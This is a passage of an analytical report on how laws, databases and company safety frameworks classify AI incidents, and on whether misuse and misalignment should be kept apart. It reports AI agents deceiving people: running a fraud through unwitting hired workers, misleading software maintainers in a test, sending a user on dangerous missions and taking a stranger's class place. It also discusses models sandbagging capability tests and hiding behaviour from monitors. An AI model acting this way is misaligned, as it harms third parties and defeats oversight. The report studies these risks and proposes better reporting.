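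Even when someone dies, it can be unclear whether the death falls into one of the categories. Jonathan Gavalas died before SB 53 took effect, but a similar death today would raise the question of whether the developer had lost control of its chatbot. The law doesn't define "loss of control". A company that can switch its chatbot off at any moment has not lost control in the ordinary sense, but on a broader reading it has if the chatbot keeps sending a user on dangerous missions against the company's wishes.

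Members of the public can also report incidents, so a freelancer or a maintainer could file a report. But they would have to explain why the incident qualifies, which they could rarely do without information only the developer has. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same gaps because they use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined SB 53, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two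 years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act has a broader category. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
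- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The word "indirectly" makes this definition fit plans that people carry out better. Harm can count even if a person's action comes between it and the AI system, whether or not that person knew what they were doing and no matter whom the system deceived. One death is enough, and there is no billion-dollar minimum for serious harm to property.

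The EU definition still requires harm, so it also leaves out an attack that a maintainer stops. Someone also has to show that the AI system led to the harm, which is what Google and the Gavalas family disagree about. A developer can report only what it discovers. If an unwitting worker in Lyon registers a fraudulent company for an agent, the developer may never hear of it.

### The MIT fields and the OECD labels

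Public databases can record events that no law requires anyone to report. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, collects AI risks from earlier research and codes the cause of each in three fields. The entity field records whether a human or an AI causes the risk through a decision or action. The intent field records whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. The timing field records whether the harm occurs before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" option for unclear cases.

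The repository codes types of risk, but the same fields can describe individual events. They improve on a single label by separating who acted from whether the result was intended. But the entity field allows only one main cause, and the intent field doesn't specify whose intent is being coded. In the pyramid scheme, the agent could foresee that members would lose money, but its operator didn't foresee this. One coder could reasonably enter "AI, intentional" and another "AI, unintentional". Neither entry would show that the woman with the form knew nothing.

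The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news articles. It listed about 17,600 of them in mid-September 2026. An event is an incident if an AI system has caused harm, and a hazard if the system plausibly could. The monitor can also classify a story as complementary information, such as an update on a past incident, or as a beneficial use of AI. An AI system writes the reasons for each label.

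An entry in the OECD's monitor can show the industry, the type of harm, the people affected, the severity and the task the AI system was doing. It has no field for whether the plan came from a person or the AI system. The entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) includes 15 news articles about one study. The monitor labelled 14 of them as incidents and the other as a hazard, on the grounds that this one reported no direct harm. The stated reason for one of the incident labels is that the chatbots' "misuse or malfunction" had led to harm. Either cause would have led to the same label, so the monitor didn't need to determine which one applied.

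A label that ignores intent is useful for counting harm, because nobody has to determine where a plan came from before recording its victims. But a researcher looking for every case in which an AI system deceived a gatekeeper would have to read the articles. The monitor also depends on journalists, who are unlikely to write about a freelancer's $20 job.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The study in those 15 articles came from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, with funding from AISI. The observatory looks for cases that the news misses. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a search of X for evidence of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and of related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

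The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. They kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

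| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first check | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5. This score means that scheming or related behaviour is more likely than an innocent explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more.

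The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts, where Claude agreed with the human reviewers slightly more often than the two reviewers agreed with each other. But such a small test can't rule out a low rate of false alarms, which matters when so few posts are relevant. If Claude wrongly gave a high score to one irrelevant post in 400, those errors would account for about 460 of the 895.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first check grew only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in incidents could reflect wider use of agents, more capable models or changes in what people report, as well as a greater tendency to misbehave.

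*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. It puts the total for 2026 at 1,664, though this may include some incidents from late 2025. July's rate of about ten a day was almost the same as in the 32 days to 12 March, when the study counted 319 incidents, although The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes July as a record. Unless the observatory changed its method, reports had fallen by June and then returned to their earlier level.

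### Who would write the post?

The observatory counts an incident only if someone notices it, thinks it worth sharing and posts evidence on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. They often operate the agents themselves, so they can see the instructions and the logs.

An unwitting intermediary, such as a woman hired to register a company, has a job description and a payment, and she may not know that her client was an AI system. Even if she later reads about the fraud, she has no screenshot of the agent planning it. The agent's operator could post the evidence, but only after noticing that the agent had been hiring people.

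Eastern Eye also describes an Australian case in which a personal agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so its user could have the place. The stranger might have noticed losing the place but would have had no obvious reason to suspect someone else's AI system.

People whom a chatbot has persuaded are also unlikely to post about it on X, because they don't think anything has gone wrong, even though they have the whole conversation. A relative may find the messages later and take them to a lawyer rather than post them.

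The scoring rules treat "user-driven misuse" as noise and give it a score of 1, which makes sense for a project about scheming. But if a criminal sets the aim and the agent invents something worse, the case could get a low score because a criminal was involved. The observatory also leaves out experiments, so it would probably not count the AISI incident, although that incident involved real maintainers.

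The highest score among the 698 incidents was an 8, given only to the attack on Shambaugh by the agent MJ Rathbun. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the attack appears to reflect misalignment rather than malicious prompting, and cite the instructions that the agent's operator later shared. But a single score can't show that the evidence of what the agent did is much stronger than the evidence of whose idea it was.

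### Three cases under five schemes

The table applies each scheme to the woman who registers the company, to Gavalas as the complaint describes him, and to the maintainers in the AISI incident. For SB 53 and the EU rules, it assumes the law was in force and covered the model. The entries are judgements based on each scheme's wording.

| Scheme | Hired worker | Persuaded user | Deceived gatekeeper |
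|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not reportable, since nobody is injured and the loss is too small | Unclear, since there is a death but perhaps no loss of control | Not reportable, since the agent deceived outsiders and injured nobody |
| EU AI Act | Possibly serious harm to property | Serious incident, if the chatbot led to the death | Not a serious incident, since the attack failed |
| MIT fields | AI; intent depends on whose goal counts; after deployment | AI or human, depending on who began the story; intent unclear; after deployment | AI; intentional; timing unclear, since it happened during a test |
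| OECD monitor | Incident, if a journalist reports it | Incident | Probably a hazard |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Counted only if the operator notices and posts evidence | Counted only if someone else posts the conversation | Probably excluded as an experiment |

The classifications differ most for the deceived gatekeeper. Under the MIT fields, this is a fairly clear case of an AI system intentionally causing a risk, but neither law requires anyone to report it. AISI published its account voluntarily. Without it, outsiders would have known only about a suspicious code change from a stranger.

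The persuaded user's case is the only one of the three that might require a report under both laws, because he died. If he had come to no harm after the failed missions, California and the EU would probably not have required a report, even if the chatbot had given him the same instructions about the truck.

### A record with separate fields

Incident records could avoid some of these problems by listing the answers separately instead of using one label. The following record, which is this report's own suggestion, has four fields, each with its own level of confidence.

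- **Origin of the aim:** the operator, the AI system, a third party, more than one of these, or unknown. The record also notes whether the aim was harmful.
- **Origin of the means:** the same options, for the method that caused or threatened the harm.
- **The person's knowledge:** whether each intermediary knew the plan, knew part of it or knew nothing. Someone who knew the plan but was misled about the reasons for it gets a note to that effect.
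- **The operator's authorisation:** what the operator asked for, what they allowed and what they approved along the way.

Confidence is high if there is a full log and nobody seriously disputes the answer. It is medium if part of the log survives or several sources agree. It is low if the answer depends mainly on one interested party's account.

| Field | Hired worker | Persuaded user | Deceived gatekeeper |
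|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the aim | Operator, harmless (high) | User and chatbot together, harmful (low) | AISI, harmless (high) |
| Origin of the means | AI (high) | Chatbot (medium) | AI (high) |
| The person's knowledge | Nothing of the plan (high) | Knew the plan but was misled about the reasons (medium) | Knew that a stranger had proposed the code, but nothing of the exercise (high) |
| The operator's authorisation | Asked for money and allowed hiring, but didn't ask for a fraud (high) | Took part in the missions; who began the role play is disputed (low) | Allowed hacking in a simulated network and open internet access, with no explicit rule about outsiders (high) |

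The hired worker's entries all have high confidence because Krook's scheme is invented and its log is assumed to be complete. A real case would usually begin with several unknowns. Shambaugh's case would list "AI" as the origin of the means with only low confidence, however alarming the attack was.

With records like these, a developer could search for every case in which the AI supplied the means and the person knew nothing, without first deciding which cases to call misalignment. An investigator could also update a single entry when new evidence arrived. SB 53 already lets companies amend filed reports.

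The fields fit the persuaded user least well. With a chatbot, the operator and the intermediary are the same person, so the last two fields overlap. The record also doesn't measure how severe the harm was, so it would need to be used with a separate severity field.

### What the record would cost

Each added field gives coders more work and more chances to disagree. If two coders agreed on each of the four fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent across fields, they would agree on all four in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Training and clear examples would help, but a small volunteer database might lack the resources to provide them.

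Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to make reporting less burdensome, which would also suit this record. A company could send a short notice while it is still dealing with an incident and the full details afterwards. It could report less urgent events at regular intervals, and a regulator could accept anonymised, combined figures for some of them. Under such a system, a company could enter "unknown" in all four fields of the first notice.

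The legal risk of filing these reports could be a greater burden than the time they take. A developer that enters "AI" as the origin of the means has given a victim's lawyer evidence that could be used against it. An operator who describes what they authorised may be admitting to a crime, and so may a freelancer who admits to having suspected something. Keeping the reports confidential would make people less afraid to file them, but it would also keep the evidence from outside researchers. Publishing the fields some months later, without names, seems a reasonable compromise, though a famous case would still be easy to recognise.

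Companies might also choose their answers to avoid an investigation. If entering "AI" led to one and entering "unknown" didn't, many companies would enter "unknown". The duty to report should therefore depend on what happened, for instance whether an agent deceived someone outside the company, and the four fields should affect only what investigators look at next.

Workers and maintainers should have to fill in very little. A freelancer can state what the job was, who seemed to be offering it, what they were told and when they began to have doubts. Those answers are enough for the knowledge field, and any messages the freelancer kept could help a developer find the account and fill in the other fields.

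## Whether threat models should keep misuse and misalignment apart

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what means and along what path, whereas an incident record describes harm that has already happened. Threat models help people choose defences. For example, a vault protects a bank against robbers but not against a dishonest cashier who has the key, so the bank also requires a second signature for large withdrawals.

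AI developers use threat models in the same way. For misuse, Shah and colleagues ask what a model can do, what kinds of people might exploit it and what they would do with it. Developers use the answers to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what test score should trigger new safeguards. But it isn't obvious whom to name as the adversary when an AI system and several people each carry out part of a plan, and some researchers think developers focus too much on that choice.

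### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes that we stop dividing threats into misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become agents, a person who wants to misuse one will mostly just give it a goal and let it act by itself. After that, events look much the same as if the agent had chosen the goal, and only "the very first bit" differs. Krook's example of a pyramid scheme illustrates this, since the woman who registers the company does the same work whoever thought of the scheme.

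Ngo also argues that the technical work overlaps, and gives several pairs of similar problems.

| Work against misalignment | Work against misuse | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what the AI does | Monitoring what users ask it to do | Much of the same monitoring system |
| Detecting an AI that behaves well until it changes course | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted in the model | Certain inputs radically change the AI's behaviour |
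| Stopping AI systems from passing each other hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards | An input leads the AI to do something bad |

Developers can use some of the same tools against misuse and misalignment, but they can't necessarily look for the same signs. Pramod and colleagues ran all their monitors on the same transcripts, and the monitor that judged the intent of the conversation did well on split requests but was useless against prompt injection.

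Ngo thinks the type of actor matters more for governments than whether it is human. States have built the worst biological weapons and will have capable AI anyway, so freely available AI models might mainly help everyone else defend themselves. People often focus instead on terrorists who might use those models to build such weapons, which is a reason to restrict the models. Misaligned AIs vary just as much. One on a single server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that a million people use, or one that runs throughout a major military.

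Ngo would therefore model "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking companies. Either the people or the AI systems might be in charge, or nobody might know which. He thinks defenders can usually tackle the problem the same way in each case.

This works well for a criminal and a model that cooperate to steal the model's weights, because both want the theft. It works less well for unwitting intermediaries. The woman with the form isn't trying to gain power or do anything illegitimate, so she doesn't belong to the coalition. Without her, the "coalition" in the pyramid scheme might be a single agent, and the threat model again leaves out the people who do the agent's work. Mythos 5 wasn't obviously after power either, since it deceived the maintainers while trying to finish a hacking exercise.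 Ngo's proposal removes the need to know who is in charge, but it doesn't help describe people who don't know they are involved.

### Outcomes that several people and systems bring about

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) finds the usual labels unhelpful for a different reason. She defines an outcome as misuse if the people involved wanted it, as misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and as an accident if it happened through error and nobody in power wanted it. She describes a case that fits all three definitions.

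In Grace's example, Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles despite climate change. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses successful. This looks like misalignment because the AI systems got what they valued, like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly, and like an accident because the lawmakers who left the decision to him may have made a mistake. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the AI's values, so it makes little sense to ask whose values it came from.

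In a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, Rob Bensinger suggests a way to settle mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator with an AI they can't control, he would call the result an accident, because the person's aim made no difference to the outcome. The rule doesn't settle Bob's case, because Bob gets the thriving business he paid for. Nor does it settle the similar, smaller case of the user who finds out about the pyramid scheme and leaves it running for the income, at its members' expense.

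The discussion followed a post by David Krueger, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Krueger objects that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when the developers should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it. He thinks hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people would selfishly accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He also thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and comes from incentives that push everyone towards carelessness.

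Several people defended the distinction. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", not "accident", suggests that nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some way of separating an AI that does what its designers intended from one that does what they never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that AI risk must involve a person with bad intentions. But he agreed that some cases are neither accident nor misuse, such as a war in which each of two countries tells an AI to win and the fighting kills everyone.

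Much of this argument is about the word "accident", which the main company frameworks don't use as a category, but Krueger's point about negligence still applies to them. If a threat model for the AISI incident named only Mythos 5 as the adversary, the recommended fix would be a better-behaved model. But AISI had also given the agents open internet access with nobody watching the runs, which a better-behaved model wouldn't correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn that splitting risks into accidents and misuse neglects structural ones, such as militaries building autonomous weapons because each fears the others will. The DeepMind paper leaves structural risks aside because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that no developer can create alone.

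### How the companies divide their safeguards

Shah and colleagues keep misuse and misalignment apart because the remedies differ, and they combine the remedies when a case fits both. This answers much of Grace's objection, since a developer can choose safeguards without first deciding what to call Bob's purchase.

The companies' safety frameworks mostly follow the same division. The main ones are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In May, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how it meets Californian and EU requirements.

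| Framework | Malicious users | Misaligned models | An AI that manipulates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Refusals that resist jailbreaks, monitoring of use, access for trusted people | Evidence that the model can't or wouldn't cause severe harm alone, oversight of its actions, limits on its access | No category for persuasion, but tricking people can be part of "long-range autonomy" |
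| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Mainly the categories for cyberattacks and weapons | A category for loss of control | A separate category, with influence operations as the main example |
| Google DeepMind | Safety training, account moderation, identity checks, jailbreak detection | Limited permissions, monitoring, auditing, alignment training | Under misuse |
| Anthropic | Filters, vetted access, tests for jailbreaks, threat intelligence | Restricted access and code review inside the company, monitoring, evidence about the model's tendencies | No threshold of its own, but developers may need evidence that models don't tend to manipulate users |

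All four frameworks concentrate on severe or catastrophic harm. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A pyramid scheme with 300 victims is far below that, and the companies deal with such harm through other policies. But the frameworks show how developers think about who the adversary is.

OpenAI lists separate safeguards against misuse and misalignment but notes that usage monitoring and jailbreak resistance would also limit a misaligned model. If a model could help novices make known biological weapons, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release. If a model is very good at hacking, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale inside the company.

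The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a separate category for persuasion, with a critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, arguing that persuasion's harms didn't meet the framework's definition of severe and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this argument entirely unpersuasive and reported that OpenAI's model o3 had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

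OpenAI still covers part of the problem under "long-range autonomy", a category it lists for further research. The category concerns a model's ability to carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction, using social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access) if needed. It would cover a more dangerous version of the AISI incident, but not a chatbot that persuades its own user over several weeks.

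The Frontier Governance Framework restores manipulation as a risk category. OpenAI defines it broadly, as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", but its examples are election interference and other campaigns of the kind people organise. OpenAI has not yet set risk levels for manipulation and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Loss of control is a separate category that includes theft and extortion by an AI acting autonomously. If an agent used hired workers to run a huge investment fraud, the theft would fall under loss of control, while the lies that made it possible might fall under manipulation.

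Google DeepMind classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Yet its threshold is a model's ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, which could also describe a model that does so for its own reasons. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that its large manipulation study measured both the model's success at manipulation and its propensity to manipulate, which is a property of the model rather than of a malicious user.

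Google DeepMind's framework classifies manipulation as misuse. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, the framework requires safeguards on its use only if the company releases it to outsiders. For misalignment, the framework also requires them for high-risk use inside the company. If a very persuasive model manipulated Google's own researchers, the manipulation rules would therefore not require any safeguards. The misalignment rules might, but only if the model could also learn enough about its situation, and hide its actions well enough, that Google couldn't rule out the model undermining human control, and a persuasive model may not be that stealthy.

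Anthropic's policy comes closest to what Ngo wants. It has separate thresholds for users who want chemical or biological weapons and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but the misalignment threshold also covers an AI that commits sabotage because someone directed it to, "either deliberately or inadvertently". Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Someone reading those logs could investigate a suspicious change to a training run before knowing whether an employee or a model made it.

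OpenAI may be moving in the same direction. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups safeguards by stage of a model's life and treats misuse and misalignment together at release. In September, however, OpenAI still described its safeguards for Astra under separate headings for abuse and alignment.

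### What depends on where the plan came from

The best argument for keeping misuse and misalignment apart is that some remedies work against only one of them. Suppose users give a model a million vague money-making tasks a month, and it starts an illegal scheme in one of every 100,000, or ten a month. If the company bans the ten users who gave it those tasks, it should still expect about ten schemes the next month, because the model behaves the same way with everyone else. If it instead retrains the model and halves the rate, it should expect about five.

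Now suppose ten fraudsters were behind the ten schemes. Banning them would stop next month's schemes, except those by fraudsters who come back under other names. Retraining the model to refuse would also help, but the fraudsters would look for wording it accepts. A faulty model doesn't look for ways around the repair as they do, unless it is hiding its behaviour on purpose.

Deterrence also depends on whether the harm originates with a person or a model. Fear of prison may stop a fraudster, but a court can't punish a model. A developer can penalise bad behaviour in training, but this changes the model rather than deterring it. Even then, Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model on its monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

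Deterrence can still work on the people around the model. If a company has to pay for the harm its agents do, it has a reason to supervise them, even when nobody told the agents to cause it. Krueger has a better case on this point than his critics allowed. A threat model that covers only criminals and rogue AI systems would leave out careless companies, which deterrence can influence.

Developers also need different tests for misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues test defences against misuse by having a team try to misuse the model, and they give the team extra advantages because a real attacker might work harder. To check for misalignment, testers have to see what the model does when nobody asks for harm, which most of the persuasion experiments described earlier didn't do. A misaligned model might also do badly on purpose when developers test its abilities. OpenAI plans to use tests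 that overcome this, or to assume the model is as capable as it could plausibly be.

### What doesn't depend on it

Other remedies don't depend on where the plan came from, and many of them are urgent. A marketplace can freeze a set of jobs, a bank can hold the joining fees and a maintainer can reject malicious code, all without knowing who made the plan. AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of the alert, long before researchers had studied the agent's reasons.

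Warning the intermediary is similar. The woman who registered the company needs to hear that the company is probably a fraud, that she should file nothing more and that she should keep her messages. She needs the same warning even if the operator turns out to be a criminal. What the intermediary knows matters more than who made the plan, because a bookkeeper who had understood the fraud all along might react to the same warning by destroying the accounts.

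A user whom a chatbot has persuaded is a partial exception. Someone like Gavalas, as the complaint describes him, would need to hear that the chatbot made up the mission, preferably from a person he trusts. That would not help with a user who had planned an attack alone and used the chatbot only for directions.

Ngo is mostly right about detecting and stopping a plan, because waiting to learn its origin would waste time. The DeepMind categories are more useful afterwards, when a company has to decide whether to close an account or change a model. A company could use one team and one set of logs to detect and stop plans, and still record each plan's origin to inform that later decision.

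### When reducing one risk raises the other

Another reason to count the two risks separately is that progress on one may make the other worse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue. Someone who wants to carry out a long, harmful plan with an AI needs it to follow instructions reliably, because the plan would probably fail if the AI pursued its own goals. Alignment techniques make the AI reliable in this way.

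Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness makes misuse harder, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. A criminal then has a model that is still helpful and honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without the helpfulness training would have been much less dangerous.

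They find similar problems elsewhere. Developers can make a model more honest by adjusting its internal activity, but the same technique can also make it more dishonest. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct its goals, protects against a misaligned system, but it also lets whoever gains control of the system change its goals to something terrible.

This tradeoff isn't inevitable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the argument that an aligned AI is by definition open to misuse, because whether it is depends on whose goals it shares. If it gave proper weight to everyone's interests, its users couldn't use it to exploit other people. But in practice, people with enough access can replace its goals with their own. A very capable AI that tried to resist misuse might succeed, but few customers want an assistant that resists them.

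The argument is about future AI that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, and the two philosophers call it speculative. They also examine only a few techniques. But the general worry applies to today's agents too. A more obedient agent is less likely to commit fraud when told to "make me lots of money", and more likely to carry out a fraud competently when someone asks for one.

A company should count harmful events from misuse and misalignment separately, because a change that reduces one can increase the other. Suppose that malicious operators cause 80 harmful events a month and misbehaving agents cause 20. New training halves the events from misbehaving agents but makes malicious operators' agents more effective, so events from misuse rise by 15%. Operators now cause 92 events and misbehaving agents cause 10, which raises the total from 100 to 102. A team would report a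 50% improvement if it tracked only misalignment, and it couldn't explain the slight overall increase if it tracked only the total.

Some measures should reduce both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest less competition to release AI quickly, risk assessments by outsiders, clear liability and identity checks on customers. They also favour training that makes a model's behaviour more stable under attack, and controls that limit what it can do. Developers could also train agents to tell everyone they hire that they are dealing with an AI and what the job is for. An honest description would give the worker a chance to refuse, whether a person or the AI came up with the plan. A malicious operator could try to get round the rule, for instance by having other software rewrite the agent's messages.

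### The case for a third category

Someone could accept that origin matters and still want a separate category for AI that acts through people. Current frameworks spread such behaviour across manipulation, autonomy, loss of control and misuse, and none of their thresholds is specifically about an agent that hires people. Anthropic mentions models that deceive or manipulate users, but freelancers and maintainers are usually not the model's users.

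Categories also affect what companies test. OpenAI continued to study persuasion after removing it from the Preparedness Framework, but the framework no longer set a level of persuasiveness that would require new safeguards. A category for AI acting through people could lead each company to assign someone to test whether its agents hire strangers for harmful work, mislead gatekeepers or send users on missions. This would be useful because existing defences are weakest against some of these plans.

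It is hard to decide what belongs in the category. Nearly every serious plan needs somebody's help, and even a hacker's agent that sends a single fake email acts through the employee who opens it. Including every such case would bring in much ordinary fraud, where existing defences against misuse work reasonably well. If the category includes only plans that came from the AI, nobody can use it until investigators establish where a plan came from, which is often the hardest thing to find out. Companies would also have one more label to argue over after an incident. DeepMind's definition of misalignment also already covers an AI that fabricates polls to win over city planners.

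A third category would also mix up two parts of a threat model, who the adversary is and how it acts. Misuse and misalignment involve different adversaries, but either adversary can act through people. It seems better to keep the two headings and ask, under each, which people a plan would need and what each of them would know. For Google DeepMind, that would mean treating manipulation as a possible sign of misalignment as well as misuse, and applying its safeguards inside the company too. Anthropic would look for evidence that its models don't deceive the people they hire or ask for approval, as well as their users.
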